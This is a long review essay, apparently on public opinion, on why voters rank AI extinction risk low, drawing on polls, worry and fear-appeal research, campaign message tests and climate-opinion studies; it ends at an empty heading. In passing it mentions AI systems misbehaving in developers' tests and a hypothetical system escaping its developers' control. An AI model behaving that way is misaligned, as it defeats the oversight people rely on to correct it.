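Believing that AI could end humanity makes little difference to how highly voters rank it as an issue. The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reported that 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). These figures are rough because the magazine published whole percentages, and the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

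The magazine's headline said these voters "don't care", but the poll doesn't show that. Respondents could choose only two issues, so neither a voter who ranks AI third nor one who never thinks about it would have chosen it.

AI ranked low outside America too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on that survey, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, unemployment, climate change and mental health.

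Such rankings may understate concern about AI in general. In the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which presents the survey's results, people expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about. For example, 57% were concerned that it would lead to mass unemployment and 60% that it would replace human relationships. Someone afraid of losing her job to AI can reasonably pick "unemployment" instead of "AI" from a list of problems. But such a list has no obvious substitute for extinction, so this doesn't explain the 25% in The Argument's poll very well.

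AI also ranks higher when people are asked about concerns further in the future. In June 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The difference from the Seismic ranking may partly reflect a real rise in concern over the year, but the two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries.

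Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. For most industries, voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Other polling suggests that people see AI mainly as a problem for society. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 55% of 403 Americans surveyed in October 2025 were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

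People may rank AI risk low because it feels distant from their own lives. Two other possible explanations have been studied for longer. Concern about other problems may displace concern about AI, and people who believe in the danger may see nothing useful to do about it.

### Competition for worry and attention

The Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase "finite pool of worry" to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who used it in 1991. The idea is that people can worry about only so much at once. If so, more worry about one risk should reduce worry about others, even when they are as dangerous as before.

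Hansen and colleagues found this pattern in a 2004 study of farmers in the Argentine Pampas. The farmers worked through the same planting decisions twice and rated several worries from 0 to 10 each time. The second time, they received a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5.

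The psychologist Elke Weber has used the same idea to explain national polls. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she attributed a drop in American concern about climate change in 2001 to the September 11 attacks, and another in 2008 to the financial crisis. But a financial crisis also makes people less willing to pay for climate policy, and may make them more likely to doubt that it is needed. Two drops in national polls aren't enough to tell whether concern fell for those reasons or because people can only worry about so much at once.

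The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because it was sudden and gave almost everyone something new to worry about. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-authored, studied the pandemic's effects in the United States, Italy and China. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), lists about 15,000 responses from repeated surveys between December 2019 and August 2020, 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too.

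A British study had a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Of four ratings of how serious climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during the lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for COVID-19.

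Yet people talked about climate change far less. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. The fall was steeper on Facebook in the United States. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that, on a typical day, the proportion of shared links that were about climate change dropped from 0.25% to 0.05% in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires, most strongly in the western states, where many of the fires were.

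People therefore seem to have limited attention, but the evidence that they have a limited capacity for worry is weak. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls that evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change did fall during armed conflicts. Limited attention fits The Argument's poll well. A voter can believe in a danger and find it worrying when a pollster brings it up, but still leave it off a short list of priorities because other matters take up her attention.

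Climate change may be a poor guide to how well worry about AI would survive a new crisis. Evensen and colleagues suggested that, after years of familiarity, climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI catastrophe is a newer idea, and people's views of it are less settled, so a new crisis might displace it more easily. Limited attention also can't explain why fewer Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI in 2024 than in 2023, because YouGov asked them about that danger directly.

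### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings make the related argument that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

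Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

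The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in scale points, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance alone.

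| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
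| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harms. Similarly, with COVID-19 and climate change, worry about one threat seemed to spread to the other. In the survey that Travis M. describes, people who were more concerned about one of 16 possible problems with AI also tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. However, some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce the same pattern.

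In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. They may have rated both near the top of the scale, which would leave little room to show that one is worse.

Participants in these experiments could rate two worries higher on a ten-point scale without having to rank one above the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence of worry than of how issues compete for a place on the political agenda. They also measured individual opinions after a single reading. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that this leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulators or institutional agendas.

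### When people see nothing useful to do

A voter can also keep a danger in mind but give it no priority because she thinks nothing she does would help. Researchers who study health warnings have long dealt with this problem. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions to alarming messages that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the person giving the warning, or avoid the subject and play down the threat. Later researchers developed theories to predict when people would react this way and when they would protect themselves.

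Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975, holds that a person's response to a threat depends on two judgements. In threat appraisal, she considers how severe the harm would be and how vulnerable she is to it. In efficacy appraisal, known in the theory as coping appraisal, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). Later versions also include the drawbacks of acting and the rewards of carrying on as before. A smoker who fears cancer and knows that quitting would help may still not try, because he has failed three times and doubts that he can quit.

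Kim Witte later developed the extended parallel process model, which puts the judgements in order and gives fear a larger part. It has three steps:

1. The person appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to her, she ignores the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid, and the fear motivates her to consider what she could do.
3. If she believes that an effective action is within her power, she takes it. If she doesn't, she tries to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

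*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls the two outcomes in the last step danger control and fear control. In the model, making a threat more frightening without offering a believable response can make people less likely to act.

A voter who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction has already made the threat appraisal, since the harm could hardly be more severe and she would not escape it. Her self-efficacy may be high too, because she can write to her representative in ten minutes. But she may reasonably doubt that writing would work. Her letter would have to help change a vote, the vote would have to produce a law, the law would have to restrain AI companies at home, and companies abroad would have to stop as well. Even if she gave each step an even chance, which is optimistic, the chance of all four succeeding would be one in sixteen.

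In most health campaigns, people can protect themselves without waiting for anyone else. A vaccine works for the person who receives it even if her neighbours refuse, although she also benefits if they accept. Preventing an AI catastrophe, however, depends almost entirely on collective action, so telling people that they personally can make a difference may persuade them less than evidence that a policy would work and that enough others support it.

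Seismic's research suggests that many people feel powerless over AI. Its respondents described technological change as something that happens to them, and 42% doubted that AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a reason for political action, and often treated retraining as their own responsibility. Workers worried about their jobs can at least retrain, but people worried about extinction have nothing comparable they can do on their own.

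None of this shows that low efficacy caused the low ranking in The Argument's poll. A voter might leave AI out of her top two because it frightens her and she avoids thinking about it, because she has concluded that nobody can control the outcome, or because she cares more about prices. A better test would ask the same people how likely they think extinction is, whether they believe any policy could prevent it, and where they rank AI.

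Weber found that farmers worried about climate change typically did one thing about it, such as irrigating, insuring their crop prices or lobbying the government, and hardly ever did more. She called this the single action bias, and suggested that one step relieves the worry that prompted it, whether or not it deals with the danger. Signing a petition about AI could relieve worry in the same way.

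### How well frightening messages work

In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles on messages meant to frighten people into action, covering about 27,000 participants. On average, these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations compared with control groups. They worked better when they told people that the recommended action would help and that they could take it, as both theories predict. But the meta-analysis found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, so a warning that offers no useful response is not necessarily harmful, contrary to what the extended parallel process model implies.

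Other researchers are less convinced. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents of such appeals argue that fear triggers defensive reactions and rarely works. In one study, cited in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, and the parents became more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. The same article notes that frightening messages seem to work better when they ask people to do something only once, such as getting vaccinated. That is a problem for political campaigns, which usually need supporters to act repeatedly.

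Researchers also have much less evidence about what people do than about what they say. A 2024 review of vaccination research, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people were vaccinated. Across the review, fear had more effect on attitudes than on intentions. If the same is true of AI, a warning could raise the number of people who think extinction is likely but barely change how many write to a politician.

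### The dispute over extinction messages

Some people who want stronger safeguards against AI catastrophe think campaigns should mostly avoid talking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, makes the fullest case for this. It was written by Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra of Blue State, and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations. Its argument relies on the psychological barriers covered above, search data, and a test of campaign messages.

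Google Trends data show that global searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed low overall. The first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside searches about AI and suicide after news reports on the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Trippenbach and his co-authors concluded that a concrete harm to a child had engaged the public in a way that warnings about extinction had not. They cautioned that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political involvement.

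The message test surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. For each question, they picked the message most likely and the one least likely to get them to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or writing to a politician.

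This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly. A simple score for a message is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. If 100 people each saw a message once, and 40 chose it as best and 15 as worst, its score would be 0.25.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children did well most consistently. Existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among older people and Trump voters. These also concern very large-scale catastrophe, so the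 poor result for existential risk may not apply to every kind of AI catastrophe.

The test shows which messages people preferred, but not whether any would have persuaded them. People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so scores average about zero across the 18 messages, however persuasive the messages are. Some theme would have scored below zero even if every message had moved people to sign a petition. Without a control group that read no message, the test also can't show that extinction warnings put people off, although the paper suggests that building a movement around them could be counterproductive.

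Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health significantly, and without it the theme scored about zero. Different messages about extinction might have done better. Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between extinction and jobs, but somebody other than Seismic should repeat the test. Seismic had a stake in the result because it had argued three months earlier that relationships, children and jobs would bring AI into politics.

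Trippenbach and his co-authors also want to prevent catastrophe, but in a different way. They argue that public anger about everyday harms could lead to safety testing, independent audits, company liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that governments might stop at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots.

Because of that admission, groups that campaign directly on extinction have a strong reply. A government could satisfy parents who want protection from chatbots without restricting the development of more powerful systems, so somebody who wants that development restricted has to explain why it is dangerous. These groups can also point to the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended surveys, in which the share of Americans naming AI as a possible cause of extinction has risen steeply since 2022. The rise shows that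 the idea can spread, but not that it moves people to act.

The public responded strongly in September 2026, after a resignation brought warnings of extinction into the news, which suggests that such warnings can engage people. This doesn't contradict the result of the message test, in which people compared short messages in October 2025, before any event of that kind.

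## The comparison with climate change: distance, experience and structure

People who want the public to take AI catastrophic risk more seriously often compare it with climate change. In both cases, experts forecast a danger that most people feel only weakly, and the activity that causes it is profitable. One country cannot easily solve either problem alone, because it would give up the profits while others carried on. If the two are similar enough, decades of research on climate opinion could help explain how people respond to AI. But that research gives little support to the usual lesson that people neglect climate change because it feels remote and will act once it affects them.

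### Who draws the comparison and who rejects it

In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on the world to treat the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis. According to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he suggested that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the United Nations. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, criticises governments for treating the two dangers unequally. It contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars in climate spending and Australia's compulsory financial disclosures with the response to loss of control over AI, which consists of little more than a handful of underfunded institutes.

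Others look to climate change for practical lessons. Congdon (2025) argued that market forces lead AI companies to invest too little in safety and to race each other, and that AI risk had not yet had its equivalent of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film on global warming. Congdon thought the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came close in 2025, but neither drew as broad a reaction. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who spent most of a career getting people and businesses to care about climate change, describes the debates about AI as familiar in form, if not in content, and warns that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn because some of the risks could develop much faster.

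In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suspects that both problems lack political will more than technical solutions. This is easier to defend for climate change, because engineers know how to generate electricity without burning coal and can measure the effect on emissions, whereas there is no agreed way to show that a very powerful AI would be safe.

Some critics do not accept that the danger is real. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that people who work in AI have been wrong in most of their predictions, and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story the industry has imposed. If he is right, AI companies' warnings are not comparable to those of climate scientists.

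Other writers use the comparison to play down climate change. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) complains that a deadly strike by an AI-guided drone got a few paragraphs in a few places while the media ran 156 articles on hosepipe bans. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), published on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That?, argues that national interests make governments more alarmed about climate change and more dismissive of AI risk than the scientific assessments warrant. People who hear the comparison may therefore conclude either that AI deserves more attention or that climate change deserves less. Some people who worry about AI avoid the comparison because it brings the political quarrel over climate change into a subject that has had less of one.

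### What sets off alarm

In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) tried to explain why Americans worried less about global warming than about terrorism. He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intended by somebody, offend people's moral sense, are imminent, and develop fast enough for people to notice the change. In his account, terrorism has all four features and global warming has none. According to notes by the blogger Ethan Zuckerman, Gilbert shortened the list in a 2007 talk to PAIN, for personal, abrupt, immoral and now.

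Gilbert illustrated the first feature with anthrax, which people feared more than influenza although it killed almost nobody and influenza killed at least 250,000 people a year. He illustrated the last by imagining a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch so slowly, over several weeks, that nobody in the house notices. Within three days, readers had forwarded the column to a mailing list on existential risks and from there to SL4, a list where people discussed advanced AI.

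In the surveys by Rethink Priorities and the Seismic Foundation, far more British adults named climate change than AI as a likely cause of extinction, and people in five countries ranked AI as the less important problem. By Gilbert's criteria, AI should cause more alarm than climate change, because a system that pursues its own goals is much more like an enemy than carbon dioxide is, AI's makers are famous, and harm to children who use chatbots provokes moral anger. Perhaps these triggers work only once something has happened, and a description of a hostile machine isn't enough. They may also matter less than Gilbert thought, since his column supported them with examples and an evolutionary argument but didn't test them.

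Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, had more evidence for a related idea, that people choose differently depending on whether they learn about a risk by living with it or by reading a description of it. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, and some decide against it. Their doctor knows the same statistic but also remembers thousands of vaccinations without problems.

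Weber and two colleagues had tested this with two decks of cards. Every card in the first deck paid $9. In the second, 45 cards paid $10 and 5 paid nothing, so both decks paid $9 on average. Some participants learned what was in the decks by drawing as many cards as they liked, and others saw pie charts of the contents. Then each chose a deck to draw from for real money. Among those who saw the charts, 72% chose the deck that always paid $9, compared with 24% of those who had drawn cards.

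People who learned by experience also gave the rare card less weight when it was a good one. Offered a choice between a sure $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10, 68% of those who had sampled the cards took the dollar, compared with 40% of those who had seen a chart.

One reason is that they may never have seen it. Somebody who draws ten times from the second deck has a 35% chance of missing the blank cards altogether. Another, which Weber emphasises, is that people update their impressions continually and give recent events the most weight. A simple version of such a rule is:

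new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (latest result − old estimate)

Suppose *a* is 0.3. After a long run of $10 cards, a person's estimate for the second deck is close to $10, so that deck looks better than the safe one. One blank card cuts the estimate to $7, and the safe deck looks better. Four more $10 cards raise the estimate to about $9.28, and the second deck looks better again. The value of 0.3 is only for illustration, but any rule of this kind gives the pattern Weber describes, in which rare events usually worry people too little, but worry them too much just after one has happened.

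Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, the equivalent of drawing the blank card in the experiment. Daily chatbot use instead gives people a long run of good experiences, which could help explain why concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024. Those experiences would be a poor guide to the danger, though, because AI companies keep replacing their systems with more powerful ones, whereas the decks in the experiment never changed.

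The experiment also makes it harder to attribute low concern to people knowing the danger only by description, because descriptions made participants more cautious about a rare loss. Weber's answer is that the risks of global warming are too delayed, abstract and statistical to provoke fear, but the card experiment didn't test that. A simpler difference is that participants had no reason to doubt the pie charts, while many people doubt forecasts about AI.

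Weber suggested that climate scientists worry more about climate change than the public does partly because they see its effects firsthand in the Arctic or on Pacific islands. Staff at AI companies who watch unreleased systems misbehave in tests may be in a similar position. This experience would explain their warnings at least as well as Ball's theory that the industry distorts their judgement, though both could be partly true.

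### Does distance explain inaction on climate change?

The best-known study of the question is often cited for the opposite of what it found. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, analysed interviews with 1,822 people in Britain in early 2010. They covered the four kinds of distance in construal level theory: time, space, social distance and uncertainty. On place and people, the answers were:

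| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change will mostly affect areas far away from here | 32% | 49% |
| My local area is likely to be affected | 53% | 30% |
| It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 45% | 32% |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | 46% | 36% |

Forty-one percent of respondents thought climate change was already affecting Britain, and very few thought the effects were more than fifty years away or would never come. Climate change did seem distant in two other ways. More people agreed than disagreed that it would mostly affect developing countries, and 70% agreed that its effects were uncertain. Forty percent also thought people exaggerated how serious it was.

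People who saw the effects of climate change as closer, sooner and more certain were also more concerned, and the measures of distance together accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern. That figure overstates how much distance explains concern, because one of the questions about uncertainty was whether people exaggerate the problem, which is almost the same as asking whether they are concerned. Thinking that the harm would fall mainly on distant places or on developing countries made no significant difference to concern.

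Surprisingly, people who expected developing countries to suffer most were more prepared to cut their own energy use, after Spence and colleagues accounted for the other kinds of distance. Distant victims can therefore motivate people, perhaps by appealing to their sense of fairness. Each extra point of overall distance on a five-point scale was associated with 0.57 points less willingness to save energy, but only 0.14 points less among people who were equally concerned. Concern therefore accounted for most of the link. A single survey can't show whether distance or concern came first, and people who don't care about climate change may well decide that it is far away.

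In 2015 McDonald, Chai and Newell reviewed the research on psychological distance and climate action and found inconsistent results. In a 2023 review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, that those who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead to more action.

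The environmental magazine Grist gives some of the figures. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 48% already thought global warming was happening, nine years before Gilbert wrote that people saw it as a threat to their futures and not their afternoons. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% considered climate change a threat to their own country within twenty years, and 41% considered it a very serious one. The review also covered 30 studies that tried to make the problem feel immediate and local, and more than 80% of them found no evidence that this worked. Counting studies is crude, because a small study can easily miss a modest effect, but if the approach worked well, more of them would have found an effect.

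Van Valkengoed worries that repeating the claim could do harm, because people who believe that nobody else takes the problem seriously are less likely to act. Americans do greatly underestimate support for climate policies. They may not make the same mistake about AI, since Americans in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey tended, if anything, to overestimate how many others thought extinction likely.

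This evidence weakens the argument that people neglect AI catastrophe because it feels far off. Climate change is the standard example of a danger that people supposedly ignore for that reason, but distance is a poor explanation even there. Consistent with this, earlier dates for job-threatening AI did not make people significantly more alarmed in Menon and Zhang's experiment. Uncertainty is a more likely explanation than distance in time or place. In 2010, more people in Britain agreed that the effects of climate change were uncertain than agreed that they would fall mostly on faraway areas or developing countries, and there is more uncertainty about AI.

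### Does living through extreme weather change minds?

Experiencing floods, fires and heatwaves does not seem to be enough to change people's opinions about climate change. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers on the question and found weak and mixed evidence of an effect.

The link researchers find between experience and views on climate change depends a lot on how they measure experience. Of 32 papers that asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather or its effects, 27 found that those who said yes held stronger views on climate change. But people who are already worried about climate change are more likely to notice odd weather or to remember weather as odd, so some of the link comes from views shaping what people report. Still, in Norway and Oklahoma, people's impressions of recent seasons matched the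 measured weather fairly well, with some bias from their views.

Studies that use weather records instead of people's memories of the weather find smaller effects. Some report that people are slightly more concerned about climate change after an unusually warm week, but the difference fades as the weather cools, and others find no effect. In the largest set of American surveys, with about 348,500 responses from 1999 to 2017, higher average temperatures in a state were associated with a small increase in worry. The few studies that followed opinion over time found little or no effect. In one study of four American communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires, feeling harmed by the event affected people's views, but living close to it did not.

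Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, used a stronger design. They used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Some lived in counties that had a federally declared disaster in the year before an interview, and the study compared them with people whose counties had none. The two groups' opinions had moved in parallel before the disasters, so any later divergence is more likely to be an effect of the disaster.

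Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no significant effect on opinion about climate change. Fires moved opinion by 0.08 points on a five-point scale that ran from denying climate change to demanding immediate action, and the effect was gone by the survey's next wave. Even this effect may be due to chance, since its 95% interval (0.002 to 0.155) barely excludes zero. Visconti and Young estimated eight effects, for four kinds of disaster at two points in time. If none were real and the estimates were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one looked significant.

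The evidence that wildfires increase support for climate action is stronger in voting data. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, studied Californian ballot measures that would impose costs to protect the climate. Living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire raised support by 5 to 6 percentage points, but there was almost no effect beyond 15 kilometres. Five points could decide a close vote, but few voters live that near a fire, so even a large fire would barely change the statewide result.

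Nearly all of the increase came from areas that vote Democratic, and in strongly Republican areas it was close to zero. People in both kinds of area saw the same smoke, but Democrats were much more likely to already believe in climate change and so to see the fire as part of it. Similarly, a British study found that floods led people to see climate change as a threat only if they blamed climate change for the flood.

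Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, looked for this pattern in a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated how much climate change had worsened six kinds of extreme weather in their country, giving an average of 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their support for five climate policies, from protecting forests, which 82% supported very much, to taxing beef and dairy products, which 22% supported very much. Cologna and colleagues then estimated the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather in recent decades.

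People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support the policies. Exposure made no significant difference for five of the seven kinds of event. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but neither result held when Cologna and colleagues accounted for land area and how many people in the country believed in climate change.

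This fits the idea that experience matters mainly when people connect it with the cause, but doesn't prove it. If the idea were right in every case, exposure would go with more support mostly among people who make the connection. The relationship was stronger among them for heatwaves and tropical cyclones but weaker for floods, droughts and wildfires, perhaps because they already supported the policies and their support could not rise much. The exposure data also describe whole countries, so they don't show which participants had lived through these events. People who support climate policies may also blame the weather on climate change because of their politics. The evidence from Britain and California is more direct, and it suggests that a disaster mostly strengthens the resolve of people who already accept climate change as the explanation.

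Such disasters don't seem to change policy much either. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Sam Rowan reported that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters appear to lead to climate reforms at any level of government.

Investigators can often establish that an AI system did a particular thing, whereas nobody can point to a single storm and say that it would not have happened without climate change. But people may not connect an AI incident to the possibility of catastrophe. The Spectator Australia describes a strike in July 2026 in which Russian operators sent a small drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and a chip on board chose the final target. The explosion killed three civilians. A reader could take this as a warning about machines that make their own decisions, but could as easily see it as one more Russian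 attack on civilians and learn nothing about AI from it.

### Comparing the two dangers feature by feature

The two dangers also differ in structure. Some differences should keep concern about AI lower than concern about climate change while nothing dramatic is happening, and others should make concern about AI rise faster when a dramatic event occurs.

**A measured record.** Climate scientists have long records of rising temperatures. AI researchers can measure what a system can do and document how it misbehaves in tests, but the claim that AI could cause human extinction still depends on argument. This should keep concern about AI lower than concern about climate change. However, a good record doesn't guarantee public agreement. In 2010, 40% of Britons thought people exaggerated climate change. Opinion about AI can also change more easily because the record is thin. People would learn more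 about AI from the first clear case of a system escaping its developers' control than they would about the climate from another hot year.

**Agreement among experts.** Bayes, Bolsen and Druckman (2019) note in *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion* that scientists agree to an unusual degree that human activity has accelerated climate change, though much of the American public hasn't fully accepted it. AI experts are divided about the risk of extinction. When fears of it surged in September 2026, Brumfiel (2026) was still asking in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* whether it could happen at all. This division should also lower public concern, and reasonably so, because people who can't judge the arguments have to rely on those who can. A panel like the one Hassabis proposed could show the public which parts of the argument experts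 accept and which they dispute, though it couldn't create agreement.

**Speed.** If Gilbert is right about slow changes, the climate warms too gradually to cause alarm. An AI catastrophe could be abrupt, but that would raise concern only after it happened. Until then, people see chatbots improve a little every few months, which is also easy to get used to. Concern should therefore be muted before a serious failure and rise sharply after one. It is hard to say how sharply from the climate evidence, since floods and hurricanes are abrupt too and hardly moved opinion in Visconti and Young's data.

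Almost everybody who drives or heats a home adds to climate change, so people who blame those responsible must include themselves. By contrast, a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, and some of their own staff say the work is dangerous. That should raise concern about AI, because people have somebody else to be angry with and can't as easily dismiss the warnings as the view of outsiders. It could also make action seem more worthwhile, since a government would have to restrain a few firms instead of changing how millions of people live, although it would still need other countries to restrain theirs.

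The critics see the companies' role very differently. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that American cigarette executives, faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. He says most twentieth-century industries defended themselves by sowing doubt about harm, whereas AI companies publicise possible future dangers. People who accept this account will hear a warning from inside the industry as marketing, and may even be reassured by it.

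His argument is stronger against companies than against their employees. A chief executive may gain from describing a product as powerful enough to end the world, but an employee who resigns over the danger gives up a salary and often a stake in the company. A motive to exaggerate also does not show that a claim is false. Many people distrust AI developers, which makes both the companies' warnings and their reassurances less convincing.

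**Chances to learn.** Climate change does partial damage repeatedly, so people can see some of the harm and adjust before the worst of it. AI catastrophe might allow much less of this. If a system escaped human control and people couldn't regain it, there would be no second attempt, though optimists such as Yann LeCun dispute that a failure would be so final. Fewer partial harms should mean less concern in advance. But the climate studies suggest that people learn less from partial harms than one would hope, even when the harms come every year. By the logic of Weber's card decks, people could also come to treat each AI incident that everybody survives as more evidence that nothing very bad happens.

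## How one event changes judgements of risk

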